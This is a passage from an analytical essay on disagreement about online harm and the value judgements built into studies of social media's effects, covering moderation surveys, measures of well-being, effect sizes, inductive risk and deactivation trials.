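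In all ten countries, a majority wanted strong action against a post that had no physical or financial effect on anyone, which does not fit very well with the idea that agreement falls as effects become less tangible. However, the post was deliberately extreme, and because it calls for punishment, some respondents may have seen it as a threat of violence. Respondents were also asked only what the platform should do. A person could want the post removed because it is vile, which in Feinberg's terms would make it an offence, without thinking that it had harmed anyone.

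Before showing the post, the researchers asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (putting free speech first) to 100 (putting protection from harm first). In every country, people closer to the protection end were more likely to want the post removed or the account suspended. The gap in support between people at the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scale in their country was 11 percentage points in Slovakia and 30 in Sweden and the United States. Political ideology predicted support less consistently. In Britain, people on the far right were 24 points less likely than people on the far left to want strong action, but in Slovakia and South Africa ideology made no clear difference.

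People who put protection first want more content removed, which is not very surprising because the two questions are closely related. The researchers used a scale to ask how important free speech is relative to the harm it might cause, so people at either end could accept that speech does harm. Someone who answers 10 may think, as Schauer does about Abrams's leaflets, that the law should protect speech in spite of the harm. Counting that person as denying the harm would overstate how much people disagree about it.

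### Americans who agree on the facts

Disputes over false posts might stem from disagreement about what is true. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tried to rule this out. In the summer of 2021 they showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two headlines, one that suited each party, and told them that fact-checkers had found both false. One headline claimed that President Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it.

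| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Some respondents ignored the fact-checkers and rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate. But the gap between the parties hardly changed among people who accepted that a headline was false. It also persisted for eight headlines that both parties, on average, recognised as false. Democrats also showed some favouritism, wanting to remove 75% of the false headlines that helped Republicans and 64% of those that helped their own side, whereas Republicans treated the two alike.

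The parties were 35 points apart on removing the headline and 22 points apart on reporting it as harmful, so some of the disagreement is probably about remedies. Reporting is an imperfect measure of what people think is harmful, though, because it takes effort and may lead to removal. A Republican who thinks a headline is harmful but dislikes censorship has a reason not to report it.

*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, which varied the harm. Each of 2,564 Americans judged 16 invented cases of people who denied the 2020 election result, the safety of vaccines, the Holocaust or climate change. Some election posts had no consequences, while others led to a peaceful demonstration or to a violent one in which five people died. Across the four topics, people were 9 percentage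 points more likely to remove posts with severe consequences than posts with none, and 19 points more likely to suspend the account. The peaceful demonstration made no difference.

This seems to favour the claim, since respondents reacted to deaths and not to a peaceful demonstration. But five deaths are much graver as well as more tangible, so the experiment can't separate the effect of severity from that of tangibility. The topic also mattered more than the death toll in decisions to remove posts. Changing the subject from climate change to the Holocaust raised the chance of removal by 13 percentage points. Respondents removed 71% of the posts that denied the Holocaust, the only posts that majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents all wanted to take down.

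Nearly everybody in the survey knew that the Holocaust happened, and only about 5% rejected the statement that six million Jews died in it. Republicans were more likely to hold false beliefs on the other topics, but this doesn't fully explain why they chose to remove fewer posts, because the parties still differed when Kozyreva and colleagues compared only people with accurate beliefs. The researchers told respondents what each post had led to, which made the task far easier than it is for a regulator, who would have to establish that a particular post led to a riot.

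Democrats and Republicans can also disagree less than they think. *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from December 2023, during the war between Israel and Hamas, that asked 3,357 Americans to imagine running a platform and to judge posts about Black, Jewish, Palestinian or White people. The language ranged from criticism through incivility and dehumanising insults to incitement. Both parties were more willing to remove posts as the language got worse, and both gave posts against Black and Jewish people priority over those against White people. The one clear difference was that Democrats also gave posts against Palestinians priority over those against White people, while Republicans did not.

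Democrats removed more of almost everything than Republicans did, including posts against White people. The gap was 4.1 points on suspending accounts for mere criticism and 24.9 points on removing dehumanising posts. Both parties moved in the same direction as the language got worse, but the gap between them did not steadily narrow.

Each side then guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats thought Republicans would be more willing to remove posts against White people than they were, and less willing to remove posts against Black people. Republicans greatly underestimated how often Democrats would remove antisemitic posts. Americans disagree mostly about how much hate speech should be removed, though anyone who judges from political argument alone is likely to think they disagree about whom it hurts.

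Party leaders may have taught their followers to value free speech differently, or the followers may have chosen a party that already suited their views. In *Valuing Free Speech*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Berry showed 3,181 Americans made-up posts in which party leaders supported or opposed regulating speech. The posts barely changed participants' views. This is weak evidence against the idea that leaders shaped those views, because reading one post is very different from hearing years of speeches.

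### Who did what to whom

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray think nearly all moral disagreement is about harm. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2017), they argue that people carry a rough template of wrongdoing, in which someone deliberately damages someone vulnerable. The more closely an act resembles the template, the more strongly people condemn it. They treat harm as a continuum that people perceive by intuition, not as an objective matter of reason. They would therefore expect two people to see different amounts of harm in the same dieting video.

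*Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), argues that people everywhere condemn obvious harm, while ambiguous harm leaves room for disagreement. This resembles the claim about tangibility, but here the level of agreement depends on how easily people can see an offender, some damage and a victim. All three are easy to see when a fraudster empties a pensioner's account, even though he never touches her. The boy who copied a stunt has an X-ray to prove his injury, but he jumped of his own accord, so people can disagree about whether the man who made the video harmed him.

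Some effects count as harm only to people who already accept a wider set of beliefs. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* calls these "higher-order harms". Its example is a small child who quickly grasps that she shouldn't bite her sister but has to learn a whole way of seeing the world before she can understand why eating pork is wrong. Seeing a fall in public trust as harm also depends on wider beliefs, about what elections are for and how much trust the officials running them deserve. A voter who thinks the count was rigged would welcome the fall.

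People also differ over who is easily hurt. Womick, Kubin and colleagues, in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, ran twelve studies of what they call assumptions of vulnerability. Co-author Daniela Goya-Tocchetto told the University at Buffalo (2026) that everybody cares about protecting the vulnerable but "we make different assumptions about who is especially susceptible to victimization". According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026), liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and groups that oppress them, while conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. When the researchers changed these assumptions experimentally, people's moral judgements changed too.

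Solomon and colleagues had expected this kind of difference to divide the parties over hate speech, but it mostly did not. One explanation is that a post calling Black people vermin leaves little doubt about who is attacking whom, so people don't have to rely on assumptions to judge it. Assumptions would matter more for a joke, or for a recommendation system that nobody designed to hurt a particular group.

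Arguments about health show that people can disagree bitterly even about physical effects. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* describes how supporters of vaccination say it prevents diseases such as measles, while opponents say it causes autism in children. Both sides think they are protecting children's health, but they disagree about the facts, and the evidence is against the opponents. The paper also describes people who condemn obesity for the suffering it causes and others who answer that the real harm comes from the stigma. Those two groups might accept the same medical figures and still weigh the suffering differently.

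Not every psychologist accepts that moral disagreement reduces to harm. A critic writing for SPSP asks whether the theory is too simple to be true, since rival theories include several separate moral concerns. Survey evidence may also be hard to interpret. Schein and Gray describe a loop in which perceiving harm leads people to condemn an act, and condemning it leads them to perceive harm. If they are right, people who call something harmful in a survey may do so partly because they already disapproved of it. The campaign against Chicago's bars that Harcourt describes may be an example of this loop.

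### A narrower version of the claim

People do not always agree less about harm as effects become less tangible. Countries agreed that clickbait hardly matters and disagreed widely about pictures of mutilated bodies. People find it hard to agree on effects of middling severity, or ones where it is unclear who damaged whom. Intangible effects are often like that, which is probably why agreement seems to depend on tangibility. Four of the earlier examples show that more tangible effects are not always clearer.

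| | Clear offender, damage and victim | Unclear offender, damage or victim |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm | A man breaks another's nose in a car park | A boy breaks his wrist copying a video |
| Intangible effect | A pupil spreads a rumour she knows to be false, to drive a classmate out | Fewer voters trust an election count |

If agreement depends on clarity, people should agree more about the two cases on the left than about the two on the right. None of these surveys tested this prediction. They also didn't compare bodily and intangible effects of equal severity, and without that comparison we can't tell how much tangibility matters by itself.

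The surveys give firmer evidence that people agree more on how to rank crimes, illnesses or hateful posts by severity than on how severe each one is. Legislatures differ on severity too, with one setting its threshold at "serious" distress and another at "non-trivial" harm. People disagree about the severity of tangible effects as well as intangible ones, so a legislator who deals only with physical injuries will still have to argue about how bad an injury must be for the law to apply.

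A better test would be cheap to run. Researchers could describe one pupil who deliberately trips a classmate, leaving her wrist in plaster for six weeks, and another who knowingly spreads a false rumour that leaves a classmate without friends for six weeks. Respondents would say whether each classmate was harmed, how badly compared with a fixed list of other misfortunes, and what the school should do. In a second version, the trip would be an accident and the pupil spreading the rumour would believe it. If answers about whether the classmate was harmed varied more for the rumour than for the wrist in both versions, tangibility would matter by itself. If they varied more only in the second version, uncertainty about who did what would explain most of the disagreement. The researchers would need respondents who consider six weeks in plaster and six weeks without friends about equally bad, and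 they might have trouble finding enough.

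## Value judgements inside studies of platform effects

Researchers running an opinion survey can let respondents say what counts as harm, but researchers who study platform effects have to decide this themselves, because they must choose what to measure before they collect any data. To find out whether Instagram is bad for teenagers, a researcher could record their mood, their sleep, their school marks or how often they see their friends. Each choice reflects a view of what matters in a teenager's life.

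### Mixed claims

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls findings of this kind mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or a statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. The judgement may be moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for a person). One of her examples is the finding that long commutes go with lower well-being. Researchers can measure commuters' moods and stress hormones, but they can't call the result low well-being without a view of what well-being is.

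"Social media harms teenagers" is a mixed claim, because testing it requires deciding which changes make a teenager worse off. "Teenagers who spend three hours a day on TikTok sleep 20 minutes less than other teenagers" requires no such judgement, because it only compares minutes of sleep. It becomes a mixed claim if the researcher writes that they sleep too little. Researchers also study "problematic" or "excessive" use, which assumes a view of how much use is too much. The claim that problematic use harms well-being therefore contains value judgements about both the cause and the effect.

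According to Alexandrova, psychologists mostly work with one of three conceptions of well-being: a favourable balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, or good functioning, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. The choice of conception limits what a study can find. A psychologist who measures satisfaction will miss someone who complains all the time but lives well, and one who measures only pleasant emotions will miss a tortured artist whose life is going well, even if the artist endorses that life.

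Findings can also depend on which measure researchers use. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that a high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Kahneman later helped revise the result about emotions, partly because the original questions were too crude to tell fairly happy people from very happy ones.

### What researchers choose before they have data

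*Social Media Harm Abatement* compares two measures of bullying. Facebook reported that 0.08% of views were of content that broke its rules on bullying and harassment, while surveys indicated that 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds had experienced bullying within seven days. Facebook's figure counts every view equally and uses the company's definition of bullying, whereas the surveys count children and let them decide what bullying is. Both figures can be correct. If a teenager sees 1,000 posts in a week and 0.08% of them break the rules, she sees 0.8 such posts on average. A regulator who sees only Facebook's figure will get a very different idea of the problem from one who sees only the survey figure.

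The choice of measure matters as much. The girl who watched the dieting videos went from 6 to 9 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which has a usual cut-off of 10. Researchers who count teenagers at or above the cut-off would record no change in her. Those who average everyone's scores would include her three-point rise, and those who ask teenagers whether they enjoy the app would record a benefit. If she had gone from 9 to 10, the first group would have recorded a new case, although her score had changed less.

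Researchers also choose a study's period and population. The sociologist Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, urges them to state their estimand, the exact quantity they set out to estimate, such as the effect of quitting social media for one week among all heavy users in the United States. Replacing the week with a year, or heavy users with everybody, gives a different quantity. Researchers often pick a short period for practical reasons, such as the cost of paying participants, but the choice can affect the conclusion. If quitting makes teenagers miserable for a fortnight and happier for the rest of the year, a two-week study will find that quitting is bad for them.

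Averages across a population can hide losses. Suppose an app improves the mood of nine teenagers in ten by 0.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) and worsens the mood of the tenth by 0.9. The average effect is zero, and whether the nine small gains make up for the one large loss is a moral question. *Social Media Harm Abatement* calls for separate figures for groups at particular risk, including the 1% or even 0.1% of users who spend the most time on a platform, so that averages can't hide "unacceptable effects". But a researcher who tests 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance should expect about one false alarm even if the app affects nobody.

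Anyone who wants an overall verdict must also decide how to weigh gains against losses. The legal scholar Foster (2025), in *Social Media, Informed Consent, and the Harm Principle*, warns that generalisations are difficult and dangerous, but then says with confidence that social media use across a population "does more harm than good". Foster grants that some users gain a sense of community but considers the damage common and serious enough to outweigh this. That may be right, but it depends on how much one teenager's new friends count against another's lost sleep, and Foster does not say how to compare them.

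### Four weeks without Facebook

A 2018 experiment reported enough figures to show the effect of the weights. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American adults through Facebook advertisements and asked how much money each would want to deactivate their account for the four weeks before the midterm elections. About six in ten named a price below $102. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of these people $102 to deactivate their accounts and used the others for comparison.

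People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time watching television alone, and more with family and friends. At the end, both groups answered questions about their mood and their lives, took a quiz on recent news and gave their political opinions. Leaving Facebook raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, lowered news knowledge by 0.19 and lowered political polarisation by 0.16.

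To say whether Facebook was bad for these people overall, we have to add the effects up, and each one needs a weight:

net benefit of leaving = (0.09 × weight of well-being) + (0.16 × weight of lower polarisation) − (0.19 × weight of news knowledge)

| Weight of well-being | Weight of lower polarisation | Weight of news knowledge | Net benefit of leaving | Verdict on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
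| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.06 | Harmful |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.09 | Harmful |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.10 | Beneficial |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.13 | Beneficial |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | +0.24 | Harmful |

Facebook counts as harmful if all the outcomes are weighted equally, but the conclusion changes if news knowledge counts for about a third more than each of the other outcomes. Equal weighting is also a value judgement, since a doctor might ignore news knowledge and a politics teacher might care about it most.

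People can even disagree about whether an effect was a gain. The leavers became less polarised while learning less about the news, and someone who thinks citizens should hold firm opinions on important matters may not see that as an improvement. If lower polarisation counts as a loss with a weight of 1, the net benefit of leaving falls to −0.26.

Adding up standard deviations is questionable in any case, because the size of a standard deviation depends on how much people differ, which has little to do with how much the outcome matters. If nearly everyone in the sample had known the same amount about the news, getting one more question wrong would have been a large effect in standard deviations.

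The result for well-being also depended on how it was measured. People who left Facebook reported better well-being in the final survey, where researchers asked about happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. When the researchers texted participants every day to ask how they felt, the difference was in the same direction but too small to rule out chance. Anyone who thinks well-being consists of how people feel from moment to moment has less reason to think leaving Facebook improved it.

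Economists often use a fourth conception of well-being, in which people are better off the more they get what they would pay for. On this view Facebook was valuable, because people wanted money to give it up. But after four weeks away, participants valued it less, and Allcott and colleagues concluded that traditional measures may overstate what users gain. Alexandrova repeats a British Treasury economist's remark, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Some economists, then, don't think of using this conception as a choice.

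### When is an effect small?

A change of 0.09 standard deviations sounds minor. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 are small, 0.3 to 0.5 moderate and anything above that large. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, which is below Cohen's range for small.

The same effect can look large if we count the people it moves past a clinical cut-off. Suppose teenagers' depression scores follow a normal distribution and 10% of teenagers score above the cut-off, which is then 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If something raises everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations, the cut-off is only 1.18 standard deviations above the new average, and about 11.9% of teenagers score above it. Among ten million teenagers, that is about 190,000 more.

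If a standard deviation on the questionnaire is five points, the average teenager's score has risen by half a point out of 27. This half-point rise and the 190,000 extra cases are the same change, measured in two ways. It can be called small because those 190,000 were already just below the line and have moved only half a point, like everybody else. But doctors use the line to decide who needs a closer check, so the change can also be called large because the extra cases would fill clinics.

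A campaigner can also choose the cut-off. With a stricter one that only 1% of teenagers exceed at first, the same shift raises the share to 1.3%. That is 30,000 more teenagers instead of 190,000, but a relative increase of 30% instead of 19%.

The calculation assumes that everyone is affected equally. Suppose instead that nine teenagers in ten are unaffected, while a tenth, chosen at random, get worse by one standard deviation. The average shift is still 0.1, but 12.9% of teenagers are now above the original cut-off, about 290,000 more than before, and a million are much unhappier. The calculation also assumes that the shift is real and lasts. The blog Replication Index objects strongly to estimating the number of depressed teenagers from experiments that lasted a couple of weeks.

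*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* recommends judging an effect by its concrete consequences or by comparison with well-understood benchmarks, instead of by arbitrary labels. By that standard, a reliably estimated correlation of 0.05 explains very little about a single event but is "potentially consequential in the not-very-long run", because small effects can add up. Foster recounts such a comparison by Jean Twenge and colleagues. The correlation between childhood exposure to lead and adult IQ is about 0.09, yet removing lead did a lot of good. For girls, the correlation between social media use and poor mental health is about 0.20, so Twenge and colleagues think the case for restricting social media use is at least as strong.

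This comparison shows that a problem can't be dismissed just because the correlation is small. It doesn't show that the two cases are equally strong, because that also depends on how much of each correlation is causal and on what people lose when the exposure stops. Children lose nothing when they are no longer exposed to lead, but many teenagers would lose group chats they value.

*Not all effects are indispensable* warns of the opposite mistake, which is to treat small effects as important without considering the arguments against their importance. Of 48 citations of a well-known article defending small effects, 31 served to justify the importance of some effect, and none of the citing articles considered an argument against it. Effects may accumulate over time or across millions of people, but other mechanisms counteract them. For instance, a teenager may get used to seeing images of perfect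 bodies, or her friends may help her laugh them off.

The dispute continues in research on social media. According to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026), the research group HLI accepts that many scholars would regard an effect of 0.09 standard deviations as relatively trivial, but argues that it could still mean substantial harm across millions of young people. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment before the 2020 election, which found an even smaller gain from leaving Facebook, 0.060 standard deviations. Felton notes that people dispute whether such results are small, and takes no side.

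Whether an effect is too small to matter depends partly on what people would have to give up to prevent it. If a free filter could undo the shift of 0.1 standard deviations, keeping 190,000 teenagers below the cut-off would be an excellent reason to offer it. If only a ban could undo it, about 53 teenagers would lose social media for each one who stayed below the cut-off. Researchers can calculate the figure of 53 statistically, but whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the others lose and how bad it is to cross the cut-off.

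### How much evidence is enough?

Researchers also have to decide how much evidence they need before accepting a hypothesis. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that this judgement should depend on how serious a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

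Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas revived the argument from inductive risk in 2000, and Alexandrova illustrates it with a drug that may cause heart attacks. Because heart attacks are so serious, fairly little evidence may be enough to accept that the drug causes them.

Suppose an official has to decide whether to restrict an app. If the probability that it is harmful is *p*, restricting it is the better bet when

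*p* > F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm, meaning a restriction on a harmless app, and M is the cost of missing a real harm. If missing a harm is four times as bad as a false alarm, the official should act once *p* passes 20%. If a false alarm is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. Two officials who agree that the probability is 50% can therefore reach opposite decisions without either of them misreading the evidence.

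The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. They can report the probability and leave the decision to other people. Douglas answers that scientists have to make uncertain judgements long before they have a probability to report. Her main example was research on dioxin, in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of rats' livers showed tumours. Someone sorting posts for a study of self-harm content faces the same difficulty with ambiguous posts. Counting them as self-harm content raises the total the study reports.

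Statistical conventions also reflect a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Psychologists usually accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, but often plan studies with a 20% chance of missing one that does. Jacob Cohen, who suggested the 20%, reasoned that a false alarm is roughly four times as serious as a miss. That ratio may be sensible for testing a theory of memory, but a parent wondering whether an app makes children ill might prefer the opposite.

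Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, pose what they call the product safety question, which is whether social media use is "reasonably safe for children and adolescents". They answer no, citing seven lines of evidence that include surveys, companies' internal documents and experiments. Their question favours caution, because we normally expect a manufacturer to show that a toy is safe. In the video game case, Justice Scalia placed the risk of uncertainty on the state, as judges usually do when a law restricts speech. A person could accept all seven lines of evidence as described and still think the Supreme Court's standard is right for a ban on videos. The same evidence might be enough to justify a default bedtime setting, since a false alarm would do little damage if users can change the setting.

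Inductive risk would disappear if researchers had perfect data, because nobody would have to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. Researchers would still make mixed claims, because even if they knew exactly what Facebook did to each user, they would have to decide how much weight to give each effect before they could say whether it harmed them.

### Can researchers leave the values to somebody else?

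Many scientists would like to avoid making value judgements. Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be value free?* describes researchers who think that deciding what well-being consists of is not part of a scientist's work. The philosopher Ernest Nagel offered a respectable version of this view in 1961. He distinguished appraising something, or judging it by an ideal one endorses, from estimating how far it has the features that some ideal requires. A researcher can estimate without appraising by writing, "If well-being is life satisfaction, social media lowers teenagers' well-being." Readers who reject that definition of well-being can still accept the finding.

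Alexandrova objects that someone must still choose what follows the "if". Researchers could use the community's own idea of well-being, but members of a community disagree. They could test every conception of well-being, but there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God. They could let philosophers or elected politicians choose, but small value judgements, such as which kinds of parental involvement are healthy, arise throughout a study. Scientists also learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to children's well-being because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions. Similarly, Ofcom's interviewers gave more importance to slow, repeated exposure after hearing what it had done to people like Aria.

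Peters (2020) defends the conditional wording against each of these objections in *Values in science*. Researchers, he argues, can report how many people hold each idea of well-being, or choose one because nobody has studied it yet. Philosophers and politicians who do their job properly will listen to what psychologists have learned about children. Peters adds that defining a term may fall outside science because it comes first, in which case a value-laden definition doesn't make the research itself value-laden. He admits that this depends on what we decide to call science.

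Peters argues convincingly that a careful paper can make its conclusions conditional on a definition of well-being. But a regulator can't pass a rule that applies only if well-being is life satisfaction, so the regulator has to decide whether to accept that definition. Peters agrees that scientists and science communicators often fail to state such conditions explicitly.

### Three rules and the danger of bias

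Alexandrova worries that scientists may not notice the values in their measures, which she calls inattention, or may impose an idea of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Her remedy has three parts.

Researchers should state their value judgements, which may take only a sentence in the methods section. Researchers studying teenagers might write, "We treat fewer depressive symptoms as better and give no weight to news knowledge." They should then check whether the result survives other reasonable judgements. If teenagers who use an app sleep worse, feel worse and see less of their friends, it hardly matters which conception of well-being we prefer. The result of the Facebook experiment does not survive if news knowledge is given weight.

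Alexandrova's third rule is to consult the people concerned when a result depends on disputed values. Between 2010 and 2012, the UK's Office for National Statistics published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public whether they were complete. The final measure combined subjective items such as happiness with objective ones such as life expectancy. Alexandrova proposes going further with deliberative polls, in which scholars, researchers, policymakers and a representative sample of those affected discuss the options and try to agree. For social media, the sample would have to include teenagers, and their answers might change as they grow up. Lucy, for example, saw the nude pictures a schoolmate had sent her differently at sixteen than she had at thirteen.

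A simpler precaution is to report outcomes separately instead of combining them into one score. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested different ways of ordering posts and named ten outcomes before the experiment began, including polarisation, news knowledge, mental health and time spent on platforms. The changes in ordering reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 on X. The paper describes the results as a complex trade-off. Readers can weigh such results for themselves, but only for outcomes that have been published. This paper covers some of the ten and leaves the rest to later papers.

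Critics may fear that letting values into measurement invites bias. A researcher who dislikes Facebook could measure well-being and polarisation, one who likes it could measure news knowledge, and both could call their choice a value judgement. Alexandrova accepts that this could happen but says there are no data on whether mixed claims encourage malpractice more than other claims do. One safeguard is to require that researchers' values play no part in whether they accept the hypothesis once they have settled their measures, methods and standard of evidence. Researchers could publicly register these choices, along with the weights, before collecting data so that other people can check whether they kept to them.

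Registration stops researchers from changing their measures after seeing the results, but they can still choose measures they expect to favour their side. Platforms can do this especially easily because they constantly run experiments on their products and can learn which measures tend to improve. Consultation can also go wrong if the organiser picks the participants or experts dominate the discussion. Alexandrova concedes that deliberative polls would be expensive, hard to arrange and uncertain to work.

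The Office for National Statistics publishes its indicators side by side, which avoids the most difficult step of combining them into one figure. A minister deciding whether to ban social media for under-sixteens can also look at the indicators side by side, but either decision gives some of them more weight than others.

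## What trials and population trends can show about cause

If the minister decided that teenage depression is the outcome that matters most, and everybody accepted one questionnaire for measuring it, choosing the outcome would by itself settle some arguments. In 2022 Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies and found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and a broad measure of well-being. But Haidt and Rausch point out that the same review found a correlation of 0.13 with depression, so people who cite the two figures are partly answering different questions.

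Even among people who agree to discuss only depression, shared values do little to explain why it is correlated with social media use. Jonathan Haidt and Candice Odgers, psychologists on opposite sides of the debate, presumably both want fewer depressed teenagers. Odgers wrote in *Nature* that studies over time suggest "young people who already have mental-health problems use such platforms more often". Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies Odgers cited don't show this. They prefer evidence such as a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which heavy use came first and symptoms rose later, though they accept that some studies find influence in both directions. Even when heavy use comes first, it may not be the cause. A girl whose parents are separating may start spending more time on her phone and become depressed months later, both because of the separation.

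### Paying people to stay off

Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gives up social media, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. According to Harvard Gazette's *Social media detox boosts mental health, but nuances stand out* (2025), young adults' symptoms of depression fell by 24.8% during a week off social media. But ICT&health's *One-week social media pause linked to better mental well-being* notes that there was no randomised control group and that the participants had volunteered, so many probably expected to feel better. Without a control group, we can't tell whether their symptoms would have improved anyway.

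The largest experiments, which Allcott and colleagues ran in partnership with Meta before the 2020 election, compared people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. Northeastern Global News' *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* puts these gains at between 15% and 22% of the effect of an average psychological intervention. In an exploratory analysis, the Instagram gain came from women under 25.

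Other researchers have pooled many smaller trials. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) covers general well-being, while *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) covers only depression. A newer review, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, covers several outcomes. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist sceptical that social media is harmful, pooled 27 studies and found an effect that could be due to chance.

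| Review | Trials | People | Average improvement, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 5,544 | 0.17 in well-being (0.08 to 0.27) |
| May and colleagues | 10 | 1,491 | 0.25 in depression (0.10 to 0.41) |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | 7,160 | 0.22 in depression (0.12 to 0.32) |
| Ferguson | 27 | not given here | 0.09 in mixed outcomes (−0.02 to 0.20) |

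The four reviews overlap, so their results aren't independent. Haidt and Rausch cite the 32 trials in Burnell and colleagues' review as evidence of consistent improvement, but Burnell and colleagues see "only weak support" for restricting use. Another review, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), covered only people who gave up social media completely. They felt neither better nor worse, according to Petrova's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (2026).

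Part of the disagreement is about how long a break from social media lasts. When other researchers reanalysed Ferguson's data, breaks of under a week made people worse by 0.175 standard deviations, and breaks of more than a week made them better by 0.156. Haidt and Rausch plausibly suggest that people who stop for a day or two are irritable and miss the apps. In the newest review, longer breaks also went with larger improvements in depression, but Burnell and colleagues found no consistent effect of length.

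Participants in a trial know whether they have quit Instagram, and many have heard that quitting is good for them, which may affect how they answer questions about their mood. Meta raised this objection to its own 2020 study, in which a randomly chosen group left Facebook for a week and reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to documents disclosed in a lawsuit, Meta stopped the work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by the "existing media narrative". The company had an obvious interest in dismissing them, but the same criticism applies to every trial in the table.

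The trials also involve the wrong age group for the minister's purposes. According to ScienceBlog, none of the 40 randomised experiments in Lind's 2026 review included anyone under 16. The average age of participants in Burnell and colleagues' review was 23.

Sceptics go further and argue that social media can't have caused most of a steep rise in teenage depression and self-harm if quitting it improved mood by only a tenth or a fifth of a standard deviation in these trials.

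### One person, for three weeks

Felton thinks this argument compares two different things. Haidt has publicly claimed that teenagers became more depressed because nearly all of them joined social media and used it for years, while the trials measure what happens when one person quits for a few weeks.

Felton's first two differences concern a person's history. Suppose Alice is 16 and has used social media for two years, long enough to form a habit of comparing herself with other girls. To learn what social media did to her, we would compare those two years of use with never having joined. A three-week trial instead compares three more weeks of use with three weeks off, which may not be long enough to break the habit, so the trial could understate the effect. It could also overstate the effect, since the pleasure of quitting might wear off after a month.

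The third difference is scale. Felton calls it a local intervention if one person quits and everyone around her carries on, and a global intervention if everybody quits. For each person:

local effect = (her score if only she quits) − (her score if nobody quits)

global effect = (her score if everybody quits) − (her score if nobody quits)

Researchers would average these differences over the whole population. The two effects can differ because other people's use may affect Alice. Her friends show her posts at lunch, so she still sees some of what she gave up. If the apps have made them anxious, their anxiety may spread to her, and if they arrange everything online, she gets left out. Newspapers may also print gloomier stories because those get shared widely on social media. Felton compares her to the one tenant who quits smoking in a cramped building full of smokers, but adds that the comparison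 doesn't imply social media is as harmful as tobacco.

Here are three invented schools, with scores on the depression questionnaire, where lower is better.

| School | Everybody uses social media | Only Alice quits | Everybody quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' use harms Alice too | 8.0 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Friends' use makes no difference to her | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Friends' use does her some good | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.5 |

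In the first school, Alice avoids one point of harm by quitting alone but loses 0.7 from being left out, so she gains only 0.3. If everybody quits, nobody is left out, and she also avoids two points of harm that came from her friends' use, so she gains 3. In the third school, friends who find support online are better company for Alice even when she is off the apps, so a whole-school ban leaves her worse off.

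If a standard deviation is five points, a gain of 0.3 points is 0.06 standard deviations, the effect Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook. A trial in which people quit alone would give that result in all three schools. So Felton is right that small trial effects are weak evidence against Haidt's claim, but they are equally weak evidence for it. Felton doesn't endorse the claim as a whole and says economic causes are also plausible.

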